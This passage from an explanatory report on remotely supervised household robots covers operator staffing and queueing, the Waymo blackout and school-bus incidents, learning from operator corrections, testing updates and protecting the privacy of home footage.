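That figure leaves out most of the work of a safe takeover. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to get oriented and watches for 15 seconds after the hand-back, I is 30 seconds and the fan-out drops to 20. Thirty robots would then need 15 minutes of the operator's time every 10 minutes, and the queue would keep growing.

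Improving the policy increases neglect time, but it may also increase interaction time, because the easy problems disappear first. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. If other kinds of requests stayed as common as before, the total fell by almost nine-tenths. A household provider can't assume that the requests that remain as its policy improves will be as quick to handle as the earlier ones.

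Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. A robot that breaks things without detecting the damage never asks for help, so its record of help requests makes it look safe to leave alone.

### Why the average misleads

Fan-out is calculated as if requests arrive with no gaps or overlaps. In practice, two robots sometimes get stuck at the same time, and one has to wait.

The wait is easy to calculate for a simple queue with one operator. Let S be the average length of a request, λ the number of requests arriving per second and W the average wait. The operator is busy for a share ρ = λS of the time. By a rule known as Little's law, an average of λ(W + S) requests are waiting or in progress when a new one arrives. Each takes S seconds on average, so:

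W = λS(W + S) = ρ(W + S)

Solving for W gives W = ρS/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

If 30 robots each send one request every 10 minutes, and each request takes 10 seconds to handle, the operator is busy half the time and the average wait is 0.5 × 10/0.5 = 10 seconds. With 54 robots, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90 seconds.

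| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 10 s | 11% |
| 45 | 75% | 30 s | 35% |
| 54 | 90% | 90 s | 67% |
| 57 | 95% | 190 s | 82% |

With a fan-out of 60, an operator watching 54 robots should have some slack, and is idle for a tenth of the time. But two-thirds of the robots that ask for help wait more than half a minute.

The calculation assumes that requests arrive at random and that many are short and a few are long. If every request took exactly 10 seconds, the waits would be half as long. The calculation also ignores the fact that a waiting robot sends no new requests, which would make the waits somewhat shorter. Neither correction changes the shape of the curve.

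A robot holding a towel can wait three minutes for an operator, but one holding a hot pan shouldn't, so the queue needs priorities. Sharing operators also shortens waits. When two operators share 60 robots instead of serving 30 each, the average wait falls from 10 seconds to about 3. However, operators who share robots are less likely to get to know a household.

None of this protects against many robots requesting help at once. If all 30 robots sent their requests at the same moment, the last would wait 290 seconds and the average wait would be 145 seconds, even though the operator is normally busy only half the time.

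### The San Francisco blackout

Remote staff can fall behind when many robots ask for help at once. This happened with Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and some taxis waited in traffic for an answer.

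More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during San Francisco's December power outage, according to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's telephone line for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

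Two months later, Waymo (2026) said it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. If all 70 had shared 1,500 stalled cars, each would have had about 21. Assuming 30 seconds per car for illustration, the last car would have waited around 10 minutes.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Asking may have been sensible for any one car, but it worked badly when hundreds of cars asked at once. Under the earlier threshold rule, the harm from an interruption grows with the length of the queue, because each request delays everyone behind it. Waymo has since changed its software so that the cars need fewer confirmations in a power cut, and has set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

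According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard when the system treats every car as independent. Household robots in different homes can't block each other, but they can fail at the same time after a faulty policy update or a regional internet outage. Demand may also peak at the same hour every evening.

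A household provider therefore needs a plan for times when it has too few operators. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes vehicles out of service or calls in more people when necessary. A household service could similarly delay new chores, which would be a minor nuisance for customers.

### When a remote answer is wrong

Remote staff for driverless cars mostly give advice instead of steering, so their errors usually come from misreading a scene. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was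 no crash.

The car in Austin followed dangerous advice, although all seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject it. The car's yes-or-no question may also have made a mistake more likely, since it encourages a quick answer from someone who has only just seen the scene. A household robot might ask "is this pan cool?", which nobody can tell from a picture. Operators need to be able to answer "I can't tell", and the robot should then treat the pan as hot.

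The agent's mistake was part of a wider problem. Waymo cars in Austin had passed other stopped school buses that school year, and in November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether a software fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

Remote staff can also limit harm after an accident. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A household robot's operator should also be able to call for help, which requires the home's address on screen and knowing which emergency service covers it. An operator who can't hear what is happening in the home will find it harder to tell a dispatcher how badly somebody is hurt.

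### Choosing and training operators

The companies' letters to Markey are the most detailed public record of how remote staff work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from the driverless-truck company Aurora, and six other companies sent their own. The table covers the five companies that gave the most detail.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Hours | Training and checks |
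|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week | Coursework, shadowing, skill tests |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | 7¾-hour shifts; 10 minutes' break per 75 worked, plus lunch | Simulation, then supervised work on private and public roads |
| Motional | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Not disclosed | About 60 days |
| Tesla | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | 7.5 hours of active work; two 15-minute breaks, plus lunch | Classroom and driving practice, random audits |
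| Waymo | Advise | Nine-hour shifts, some overnight | A test for each type of request; recertification every six months |

Waymo certifies people for one type of request at a time, which would suit household work. An operator might qualify for laundry first and for kitchens much later. Tesla's limits on direct control would also work well for household robots. Its staff can start driving only when the car is stationary and the software has checked the connection.

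Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which matter as much when a household operator sorts laundry or judges distances on a screen. May Mobility checks a national sex offender database, which seems more important for operators who will see into homes with children than for those at a taxi service. PYMNTS reported that Tau's operators are background-checked employees, and Fortune (2025) described NEO's remote operators as 1X employees. No licence exists for operating a robot around small children, so a household provider has to design the whole test itself.

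### Shifts, pay and location

Mackworth's results apply less to Aurora's 12-hour shifts, because its staff answer requests from trucks and leave their desks for breaks. Tau's operators steer robots continuously, so their work is closer to driving. May Mobility's break every 75 minutes is a better model for that work, though its staff don't steer either. On a two-hour visit, a break means pausing the robot or changing operators. A change needs the same care as any other takeover, since the new operator won't know where the child went.

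What a company measures also affects safety. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long staff take to connect and resolve a request. Under pressure to be quick, someone operating a household robot could skip the seconds needed to get oriented. A better measure would include what happens after the operator hands back control, such as whether the robot needs help again within a minute.

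Waymo also suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained. This keeps someone who has misunderstood a task away from live vehicles, but it could discourage people from reporting their own near misses. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. A company can adopt both policies if operators lose no pay while retraining.

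None of the seven letters gives a wage for operators. Tau's budget for them looks tight even at its newer price. Newsroom America reported that price as $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots. With one operator per robot, that brings in $30 per operator-hour if a visit lasts one hour and $15 if it lasts two, while San Francisco's minimum wage is more than $19. Such a provider has a strong incentive to give each operator more robots or to hire in a country with lower wages.

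In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, the robotics editor Steve Crowe (2025) proposed making remote labour the business, with workers miles away operating robots in homes and hotels. Distance adds delay, which matters when those workers steer the robot. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, and its median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States. If the delay is the same in both directions, a robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels 25 cm in the round trip from abroad and 15 cm in the round trip from within the country. The difference hardly matters for a spoken instruction such as "fold the towel".

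Markey's office objects to overseas staff for other reasons too, including foreign data laws and the lack of a US driving licence. But the agent who misread the school bus was in Michigan, so hiring locally does not guarantee good judgment. For household work, speaking the family's language and recognising a local brand of bleach may matter more than where the operator works.

When all operators work at one site, a problem there can interrupt service. Tau's operators all work in San Francisco, and during the reporter's first visit the robot stalled repeatedly and left early. Weinzierl blamed heat that had shut down the operator's equipment. Waymo has four centres and automatically moves work to another if one fails. A small household provider may not be able to afford a second centre, but it can keep spare equipment and a few trained people elsewhere.

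Customers and regulators can't check any of these staffing levels without knowing the intervention rate and the number of robots per operator. All seven driverless-vehicle companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff intervene, and Waymo wouldn't give San Francisco officials its ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy centre at George Mason University, said the blackout showed the need to regulate remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, limit delay and require reporting. The bill covers vehicles, so a household robot provider could still choose its own ratio and keep it secret.

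## Training policies on operator sessions

A provider that wants fewer takeovers can train its policy on recordings of earlier ones. Weave feeds its operators' corrections back into its model and sends its robots an update every week, according to Sacra's *Weave Robotics*. The recordings show where a policy fails, but they also contain the operators' own mistakes. An update that makes a robot better at one chore can also make it worse at another.

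### From a recording to a new policy

Take the earlier load of laundry, and suppose that it lasted 45 minutes and that the operator spent 10 seconds straightening the trouser leg. The session could become training data like this:

1. The robot records its camera images, joint positions and instruction, along with both sides' commands and who had control.
2. Software cuts the recording at every handoff and at the end of every garment.
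3. Reviewers label each piece with the chore, the result and the reason for any takeover.
4. The provider filters out pieces it should not use, such as a correction that made things worse or footage the household has not agreed to share.
5. Engineers train a new policy on what remains, mixed with older data.
6. They test it on chores and homes that they kept out of training.
7. The provider releases it to a few robots, and to the others only if those do well.

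If the robot records 50 commands a second, the correction supplies 500 of the session's 135,000 examples, or about 0.4 percent. Much of the research on learning from takeovers is about how to use that small share.

A provider does not have to build the model itself. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets other companies upload robot data and fine-tune its models on that data.

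### Why small errors compound

The simplest way to train on a session is *behaviour cloning*, in which the network learns to predict the operator's movement at each moment of the recording. This method treats each moment as a separate example, even though a robot's movements change what its cameras see next. If the gripper misses a trouser hem by two centimetres, the next image may look unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes a bigger mistake more likely.

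*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bounds on this effect. Suppose a chore takes T steps, a policy trained by plain imitation has probability ε of choosing a wrong action at each step, and the loss at each step is at most 1. The policy's total loss then exceeds that of the person it imitates by at most εT².

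The loss grows with the square of the number of steps, T, when the policy never recovers from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that if the chance of an error at each step is ε, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the policy then loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of about εT²/2 when εT is small.

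If a fold takes 200 steps and ε is 0.001, a policy that never recovers loses about 19 steps on average, and the bound is 40. Doubling the fold to 400 steps nearly quadruples the average loss, to about 70.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current policy attempts the task, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and engineers retrain the policy on the old and new data together, then repeat the process. After enough rounds, the policy loses at most about uεT extra steps, where u is the most steps that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert acts from then on. When u is 1, this is the often-quoted εT, or 0.2 steps for the 200-step fold. If a mistake takes up to five steps to correct, u is 5 and the bound is 1 step.

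These bounds are upper limits, so actual losses may be lower. With ε at 0.01, the plain-imitation bound for the same fold would be 400 lost steps, which is uninformative because the fold has fewer steps than that. For plain imitation, ε is the error rate in situations the expert reached, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations the policy reached, which may be harder. The term u is small only if mistakes are reversible. An operator can redo a crooked sleeve but not a broken glass. In the worst case, u grows with T, and DAgger's bound is no better than plain imitation's.

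Later theory has moved the bounds in both directions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain imitation with a common training loss can keep error growth proportional to T. Their result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a network that can represent that expert and uses the same parameters at every step. Under those conditions, DAgger-style correction has no general advantage.

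*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as joint angles are, a smooth, simple policy trained only on demonstrations can have errors that grow exponentially with T, even if the physical system dampens small disturbances. The classic bound doesn't rule this out, because it counts each action as right or wrong, and a robot's joint angle almost never matches the operator's exactly.

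They also found ways to reduce the problem. Policies that plan several movements at once, as many robot policies now do, performed better in their simulations, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can keep plain imitation on track. The theory supports collecting varied demonstrations as well as corrections, but a household provider can't use it to predict how many takeovers an update will prevent.

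### How a takeover labels the data

DAgger requires the expert to supply an action at every step. In a household service, a remote operator supplies actions only after taking over, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't fully apply. The timing of a takeover is still informative, because the policy's actions just before it are suspect and the operator's actions after it show a way to recover.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a training method based on this idea. The operator in the study took about two seconds to react to a mistake, so Sirius ignores the 15 robot actions before each takeover. It then weights the corrections to make up half of the training data. Each example's weight is the target share for its category divided by that category's actual share. If corrections are 5 percent of the recordings, each one counts 0.5/0.05 = 10 times.

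Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds of work and retraining, it had the highest success rate on all four, ahead of the best earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on the real robot. In simulation, Sirius performed best when corrections made up half of the training data. The policy learned too little from the corrections when their share was smaller, and the data became less varied when it was larger.

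That rule would need changing for a robot that seldom needs help. In the 45-minute laundry load, corrections are 0.4 percent of the recording, so each would count about 135 times. A single clumsy correction could then have a large effect on the policy.

The two-second window is also too simple for a home. A policy might keep turning a trouser leg over for a minute before an operator connects, or it might make a mistake long before the trouble appears. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket for ground coffee, into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle. Training should discourage that grasp, but a short window before the takeover would miss it.

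Other takeovers have nothing to do with a mistake. An operator may step in because a toddler has entered the room, or because of a false alarm. In the earlier example, where failures were rare, about five in six of the detector's alerts were false. A provider that treated the actions before every takeover as bad would often discourage good ones, so reviewers need to label the reason for each takeover.

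*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) adds the operator's reason for a correction to the training data. The operator corrects the robot and describes the problem in words, for example that a mug must stay upright while the robot puts it on a plate. A vision-language model turns the correction and the description into a rule that specifies when it applies and what to avoid. The software checks the rule against every recorded correction of the same kind. The next time the robot works, the policy proposes several movements and the software uses the rule to choose among them.

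With five to eight corrections per task, OopsieRecover raised average progress on real-robot tasks to 61.0 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method. The policy itself does not change, so the rule should not affect unrelated chores. But the software sets the rule's trigger at the lowest warning score just before any takeover, so one needless takeover could make the rule apply far too often.

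Operators also correct the same problem in different ways. *BEE* (2026) describes a system that learns how consistent people's corrections are in each direction of movement. If operators all lower the gripper by the same amount but approach from different sides, the policy has to lower it by about that amount but can find its own approach by trial and error. BEE scored 91.2 percent on average, against 57.5 and 42.1 percent for two other trial-and-error methods.

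### Physical Intelligence's experiments

*Reinforcement learning*, which is learning from the results of trial and error, lets a robot improve on details that operators don't correct, such as speed. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines it with demonstrations and corrections in a method called Recap.

Recap trains a second network to estimate how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Suppose the estimate is 100 steps and falls to 80 after the robot has taken 10. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10, so those actions were better than expected. If the estimate is still 100, they were worse. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot is working, the software always gives the policy the positive label.

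The table compares the final policy with the same policy after it had trained on demonstrations of the task but before it had practised. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on a button-up shirt) | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled; about half as many failures |
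| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled; about half as many failures; success above 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 s | 97% success |

Amin and colleagues also compared Recap with two established reinforcement learning methods, AWR and PPO, on T-shirts and shorts. Both had much lower throughput than Recap with the same data. In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

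These results show that practice helps and that a provider can combine it with operators' corrections, but not how much the corrections contributed. The robots that folded T-shirts and shorts practised for two rounds of 300 attempts each, and the collar task used two rounds of 600, all without corrections. For boxes, each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, but the study had no version that left the corrections out.

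Recap labels every correction as positive, which assumes that operators always correct well. Yet Amin and colleagues themselves write that taking over is disruptive, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections mostly fix large mistakes.

The company went further in April 2026 by training one general model on demonstrations, operators' corrections and earlier models' attempts, including failures (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). People scored the quality of each attempt from 1 to 5 and marked the parts with mistakes, and the software added the attempt's length to these labels. After training, the software prompted the model for fast work of quality 5 with no mistakes.

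The general model matched the success rates of the specialised π∗0.6 policies and had higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes. Two other versions, one trained without the labels and one without the earlier models' attempts, did worse on every task in that comparison. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) explains that unlabelled data of poor quality could teach the model to work poorly. A provider that saves every session therefore needs to pay for labelling as well as storage.

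Operators may supply a smaller share of the useful data in future. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method in which 96 robots share their attempts and results, and the policy improves without further demonstrations or corrections. 1X (2026) said in a launch announcement that NEO could begin to collect its own data and learn new skills from it, but the announcement included no success rates.

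### Where Weave's figures come from

Weave reported that adding its laundry data to a model's training cut missed grasps by 42 percent and interventions by 50 percent. The figures describe Weave's own robots running its supplier's model, and they appear in a section Weave wrote for *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, which Physical Intelligence (2026) published in February. Sacra cites this as "a third-party report," although the figures come from the companies themselves.

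Weave compared two versions of Physical Intelligence's π0.6. Both went through fine-tuning, the last and narrowest stage of training. One version's *pre-training*, the earlier and broader stage, had also included Weave's data. Weave counted interventions per full load of laundry and the times the robot missed two or more grasps in a row.

The comparison therefore tested whether including a company's data in the early stage of training helps, not whether operator data helps at all. Weave doesn't say how much of that data came from corrections and how much from ordinary demonstrations, so the result can't show that the corrections caused the improvement. The page's videos come from a laundromat in San Francisco, where a robot folds far more laundry than it would in a home.

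The page also doesn't give the number of loads. If each version had folded one load, with 10 interventions for the old version and 5 for the new one, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 15 percent of the time. If each had folded ten loads, with 100 interventions for the old version and 50 for the new one, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop. The improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

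### What operators can teach by mistake

A policy can copy an operator's bad habits. An operator in a hurry might yank a sleeve straight, and a method that labels every correction as good would teach the policy to yank sleeves. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy by plain imitation on all their recordings, the policy performed poorly because it copied the poor actions in them. A provider can instead judge corrections by their results, for example by keeping a correction only if the robot then finished the step without more help.

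Operators may also act on information that the policy doesn't have. Suppose the takeover display shows "child aged 2", and an operator moves a pair of scissors from the table to a high shelf. The policy's input includes the scissors and the shelf but not the note. It might learn to put scissors on high shelves in every home, including the home of someone who uses a wheelchair. If other operators leave scissors on the table in homes without children, the training data will contain two different actions for what looks like the same situation.

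The best fix is to give the policy the same information the operator had, or else to leave out the corrections that depend on it. Part of the gap is easy to close, because an operator taking over sees several seconds of recent video, and π0.7 can take in up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart.

Corrections are also a skewed sample, since they come from moments when something went wrong. A policy that trains mostly on trousers with one leg inside out may reach into legs that are fine. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a similar problem. When every recording of a scene shows the same behaviour, the model tends to repeat it there, whatever the instruction. They tested for this by asking models to do the opposite of what the data showed, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the tub for dishes. π0.7 did much better than earlier models. A provider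 could run similar tests after adding many corrections of one kind.

Finally, an update can damage a policy's existing skills. In the box task, throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. A provider that released the policy after the first round would have made its customers' robots slower. To keep the policy from drifting, Amin and colleagues started each round from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version.

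Broad test scores can miss a weakness in the skill an update is meant to improve. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), updates to a driving policy improved two target skills and largely preserved the others. But in a more detailed test, the car's braking was still limited after a pedestrian suddenly appeared. A household equivalent would be a robot that succeeds more often at clearing the table but still doesn't stop when a child reaches across it.

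### When a falling intervention rate misleads

Providers have good reason to watch the intervention rate, because each takeover takes up an operator's time. But the rate is seriously limited as a measure of how well the policy works, because it counts only the problems that operators acted on.

In an invented example, the same policy attempts 1,000 subtasks in January and another 1,000 in June. It fails equally often in both months, but by June each operator is watching more robots and notices fewer of the failures. For simplicity, assume every takeover is justified.

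| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Times the policy goes wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Takeovers | 90 | 60 |
| Failures nobody catches | 10 | 40 |

The intervention rate has fallen by a third, and the household has four times as many bad results.

Easier work can have the same effect. Suppose T-shirts need a takeover 2 percent of the time and trousers 30 percent. A hundred garments, half of each kind, need 16 takeovers. Customers then learn that the robot struggles with trousers and fold more of them by hand, so the next hundred garments include only 20 pairs. Meanwhile, an update to the policy raises the takeover rates to 3 and 35 percent. The second hundred garments need 2.4 + 7 = 9.4 takeovers, about 40 percent fewer, even though the robot has become worse at folding both kinds.

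The research has some of the same limits. In Liu and colleagues' study, the share of the work under human control fell with each round, but a single operator decided when to step in. They acknowledge that the result may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk, and that the share is a crude measure of workload. The operator and robot together did complete every task, which rules out the simplest explanation for the decline, that the operator was letting the robot fail.

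A provider can guard against these errors in several ways:

- Report takeovers separately for each chore and type of object, or recalculate the total for a fixed mix of work.
- Have reviewers check a random sample of the work that nobody corrected. In the invented example, a sample of 200 uncorrected subtasks would turn up about two failures in January and eight or nine in June.
- Measure how many failures operators catch, using simulated failures or old recordings with known mistakes.
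- Count operator minutes as well as takeovers, since a few long sessions can replace many short ones.
- Track outcomes that don't depend on operators, such as breakages, complaints and chores the household had to redo.

To judge an update, the provider can run the old and new policies during the same weeks, assigning them to robots at random without telling the operators which one a robot is running. Changes in staffing or laundry then affect both policies equally.

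### Testing and releasing an update

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes testing on data from conditions that never appear in training, followed by replay tests, staged deployment and release gates. For household robots, the test data should come from whole homes that engineers kept out of training. If they set aside random clips, the same sofa could appear in both the training and test data, and the test would overstate how well the policy works in new homes. Figure's trial in 30 rented homes is a good model, though few providers could repeat it every week.

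In a replay test, engineers run the new policy on old recordings and compare its proposed movements with what the robot or operator did. This is safe, takes few resources, and can catch an update that makes the gripper close too early. But the recorded images don't respond to the new policy's choices. If the policy would have moved the glass somewhere else, the recording can't show what would have happened next, so the test misses compounding errors. Engineers therefore also have to test the policy in simulation and on real robots.

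A staged release then limits how many homes a bad update can reach. A provider might start with 10 robots in its own test homes, move to 100 customers' robots with extra operators on duty, and then update the rest. It should set the conditions for each stage in advance, such as no increase in breakages and no clear drop in the success rate for any chore. It also needs to keep the old version ready to restore, especially since it may be liable for harm from a faulty update.

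Serious incidents, such as burns, are much harder to test for because they should be rare. If none occur in n hours of testing, the *rule of three* puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/n per hour, with 95 percent confidence. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5 percent gives rn = ln 20, which is about 3.

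A thousand hours without a serious incident is therefore consistent with a rate as high as about 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots working two hours a day would have about six serious incidents a day. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of that length can't establish it. The provider would need about 300,000 hours without an incident, or 150 days of work by the whole fleet, to lower the upper limit to 1 per 100,000 hours. A single incident during the test would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

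The rule also assumes that testers notice every incident and that the test homes resemble the customers' homes. A thousand hours in homes without children provides very little evidence about homes with toddlers. If operators were ready to take over throughout the test, the result applies to the policy under that level of supervision, so a provider can't rely on it after doubling the number of robots per operator.

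Weekly updates make the problem worse. The fleet of 1,000 robots works 14,000 hours in a week, and a week without a serious incident is still consistent with an average of up to three a week. Strictly speaking, the count restarts with each new version. A provider can release large changes less often and track near misses, such as a hand stopping just short of a child, which are common enough to compare between versions. It can also keep the collision filter, force limits and safe hold in separate software that the weekly updates don't change. Evidence about those safeguards can then build up over months, although a new policy may still put them in situations that have not come up before.

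## Protecting privacy and telling the household who is in control

The recordings that improve a robot's policy also show the inside of people's homes, and often the people in them. Anyone deciding whether to let such a robot in needs to know what the cameras capture, who can watch the video, how long the provider keeps it, and how to tell when a person is controlling the robot.

### Where Tau's footage goes

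Tau's service is a useful example to follow from start to finish because the company publishes fairly detailed rules. Cameras on each robot's head and two wrists record the whole visit. KTVU reported that customers cannot opt out. Tau also logs depth and spatial data, readings from the robot and every movement the operator commands, according to The Gadgeteer. If two robots with three cameras each come for an hour a week, they record 2 × 3 × 52 = 312 hours of video a year. The wrist cameras get closest to private things because they move with the hands. A robot clearing a table could film a bank statement from 20 centimetres away.

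The live feed goes only to the operator's station in Tau's building. Supervisors and support staff can open the stored video after a complaint or a safety problem, and Tau's engineers and data contractors also have access. One contractor, which labels the footage, can only view it. Unlike the live feed, Tau lets people open stored video from outside the building.

The video is used for training with faces unblurred. Tau tells customers, "There is no separate, sanitized copy." In the post *Removing personally identifiable information from camera streams*, a user of the data-sharing site Hugging Face also pointed out unblurred faces, including an operator's, in a sample dataset from the robot maker AgiBot.

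Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it. Its licence to use the footage never expires, even if the customer closes the account. Tau also records what the robot cleaned on each visit, how long it took and what went wrong, and keeps this service record for seven years.

A deletion request is most effective if Tau receives it before training on the video. After that, Tau will stop using the video but says it cannot "un-train" a model, so the customer can no longer withdraw the video's contribution. Training a policy on video from one visit probably does little harm to privacy, since a policy outputs movements, not pictures. The harm could be larger if Tau used the footage to train a model that generates video.

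A provider willing to pay for retraining can undo the training on a deleted visit by retiring the model and training a new one without that visit. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' photos. A provider that restarts each round of training from the same pre-trained model, as Physical Intelligence did with π∗0.6, could leave deleted visits out of the next round, as long as they were not used in pre-training.

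### What 1X and Weave offer

Owners of 1X's NEO robot can use an app to decide when an operator may take control and for which tasks, The Jerusalem Post reported. They can also mark areas as off-limits and have the software blur people in the operator's view. Nobody can take control without the owner's approval. Rings at the robot's ears light up as a signal to people nearby.

These controls do little to address stored video, since blurring the operator's view does not necessarily blur the recording. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated on 27 October, covers data from the company's website, such as payment details and cookies, and does not mention footage from a robot. 1X does not appear to have published a separate policy for NEO. The website policy lets 1X transfer personal information if the company merges or is sold. If a robot policy had the same clause, a family's footage could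 go to a company the family did not choose.

Weave limits what its specialists receive during a correction to head and wrist camera video and diagnostic data, without audio, according to Sacra. For the load of laundry described earlier, a person would watch live for only 10 seconds. But the corrections go into training, so some of the video is kept after the session. The cameras on a robot that moves around would also capture far more of the home than those on Isaac 0, which stays at its table.

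Weave said in its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator that the camera on its mobile robot Isaac folds away and turns off when the robot is idle. Noqta reported that a newer model, Isaac 1, has a hardware control for disabling the camera, but that Weave has not fully disclosed the rules for operator access.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's approval of sessions (1X) | Operators connecting unannounced | Other people at home, who did not approve; recordings made while the policy steers |
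| Excluded rooms (1X, Tau) | The robot filming inside the room | The view through an open door |
| Blurred people (1X) | An operator recognising a face | Letters, medicines and family photos; possibly the stored video |
| No audio (Tau, Weave) | Strangers overhearing conversations | Everything visible |
| Short sessions with few cameras (Weave) | Long live viewing | Whatever is near the table at that moment; stored clips |
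| Folding or disabled camera (Weave) | Images while the camera is off | Everything the camera sees during work |
| Live feed confined to one site (Tau) | Operators watching from home | Stored video, which people can open elsewhere |
| Deletion on request (Tau) | Future use of the video | Models already trained |

How well excluding a room protects privacy also depends on how the exclusion is enforced. Tau gives its operators a list of off-limits areas before the visit and relies on them to follow it. A limit in the robot's software would still work if the operator forgot or ignored the list.

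### Experiments with filtered video

A filter is useful only if the operator can still do the chore. Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*. Eighteen people controlled a two-armed robot hidden behind a barrier. They had four minutes to put three objects into a box, then took a quiz on what they had noticed, such as medication or political literature. In another task, they used the robot to find out as much as they could about the objects.

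Everyone tried three views. The clean view showed the normal picture. The obscured view merged the image into patches of even colour, shifted the colours and hid the background. The box view replaced each object with a plain box.

People put away about as many objects with the obscured view as with the clean one, though they found it slightly harder to use. The filter affected snooping much more. With the clean view, people scored twice as high on the quiz when they were trying to gather information as when they were not, because they pushed objects around to read the labels and held them up to the camera. With the other two views, trying to snoop did not significantly improve their scores. People found the box view difficult at first but improved greatly with practice, which is encouraging for a service with professional operators.

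Butler and colleagues studied a single simple task and did not measure whether people knocked more things over with the filters on. A robot that has to find a stain on a shirt would need more detail than one putting a bottle in a box.

The right filter depends on what it has to hide. *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments, the first of which showed 140 people videos from a robot in an office. Blurring hid nearly all the titles of embarrassing books but still let viewers see that there were books on the shelf. It did not hide the presence of laptops and screens. Blacking them out or painting over them with the background worked better, but stray cables still revealed some of them, and one viewer reported "2 laptops on chairs blocked by black squares."

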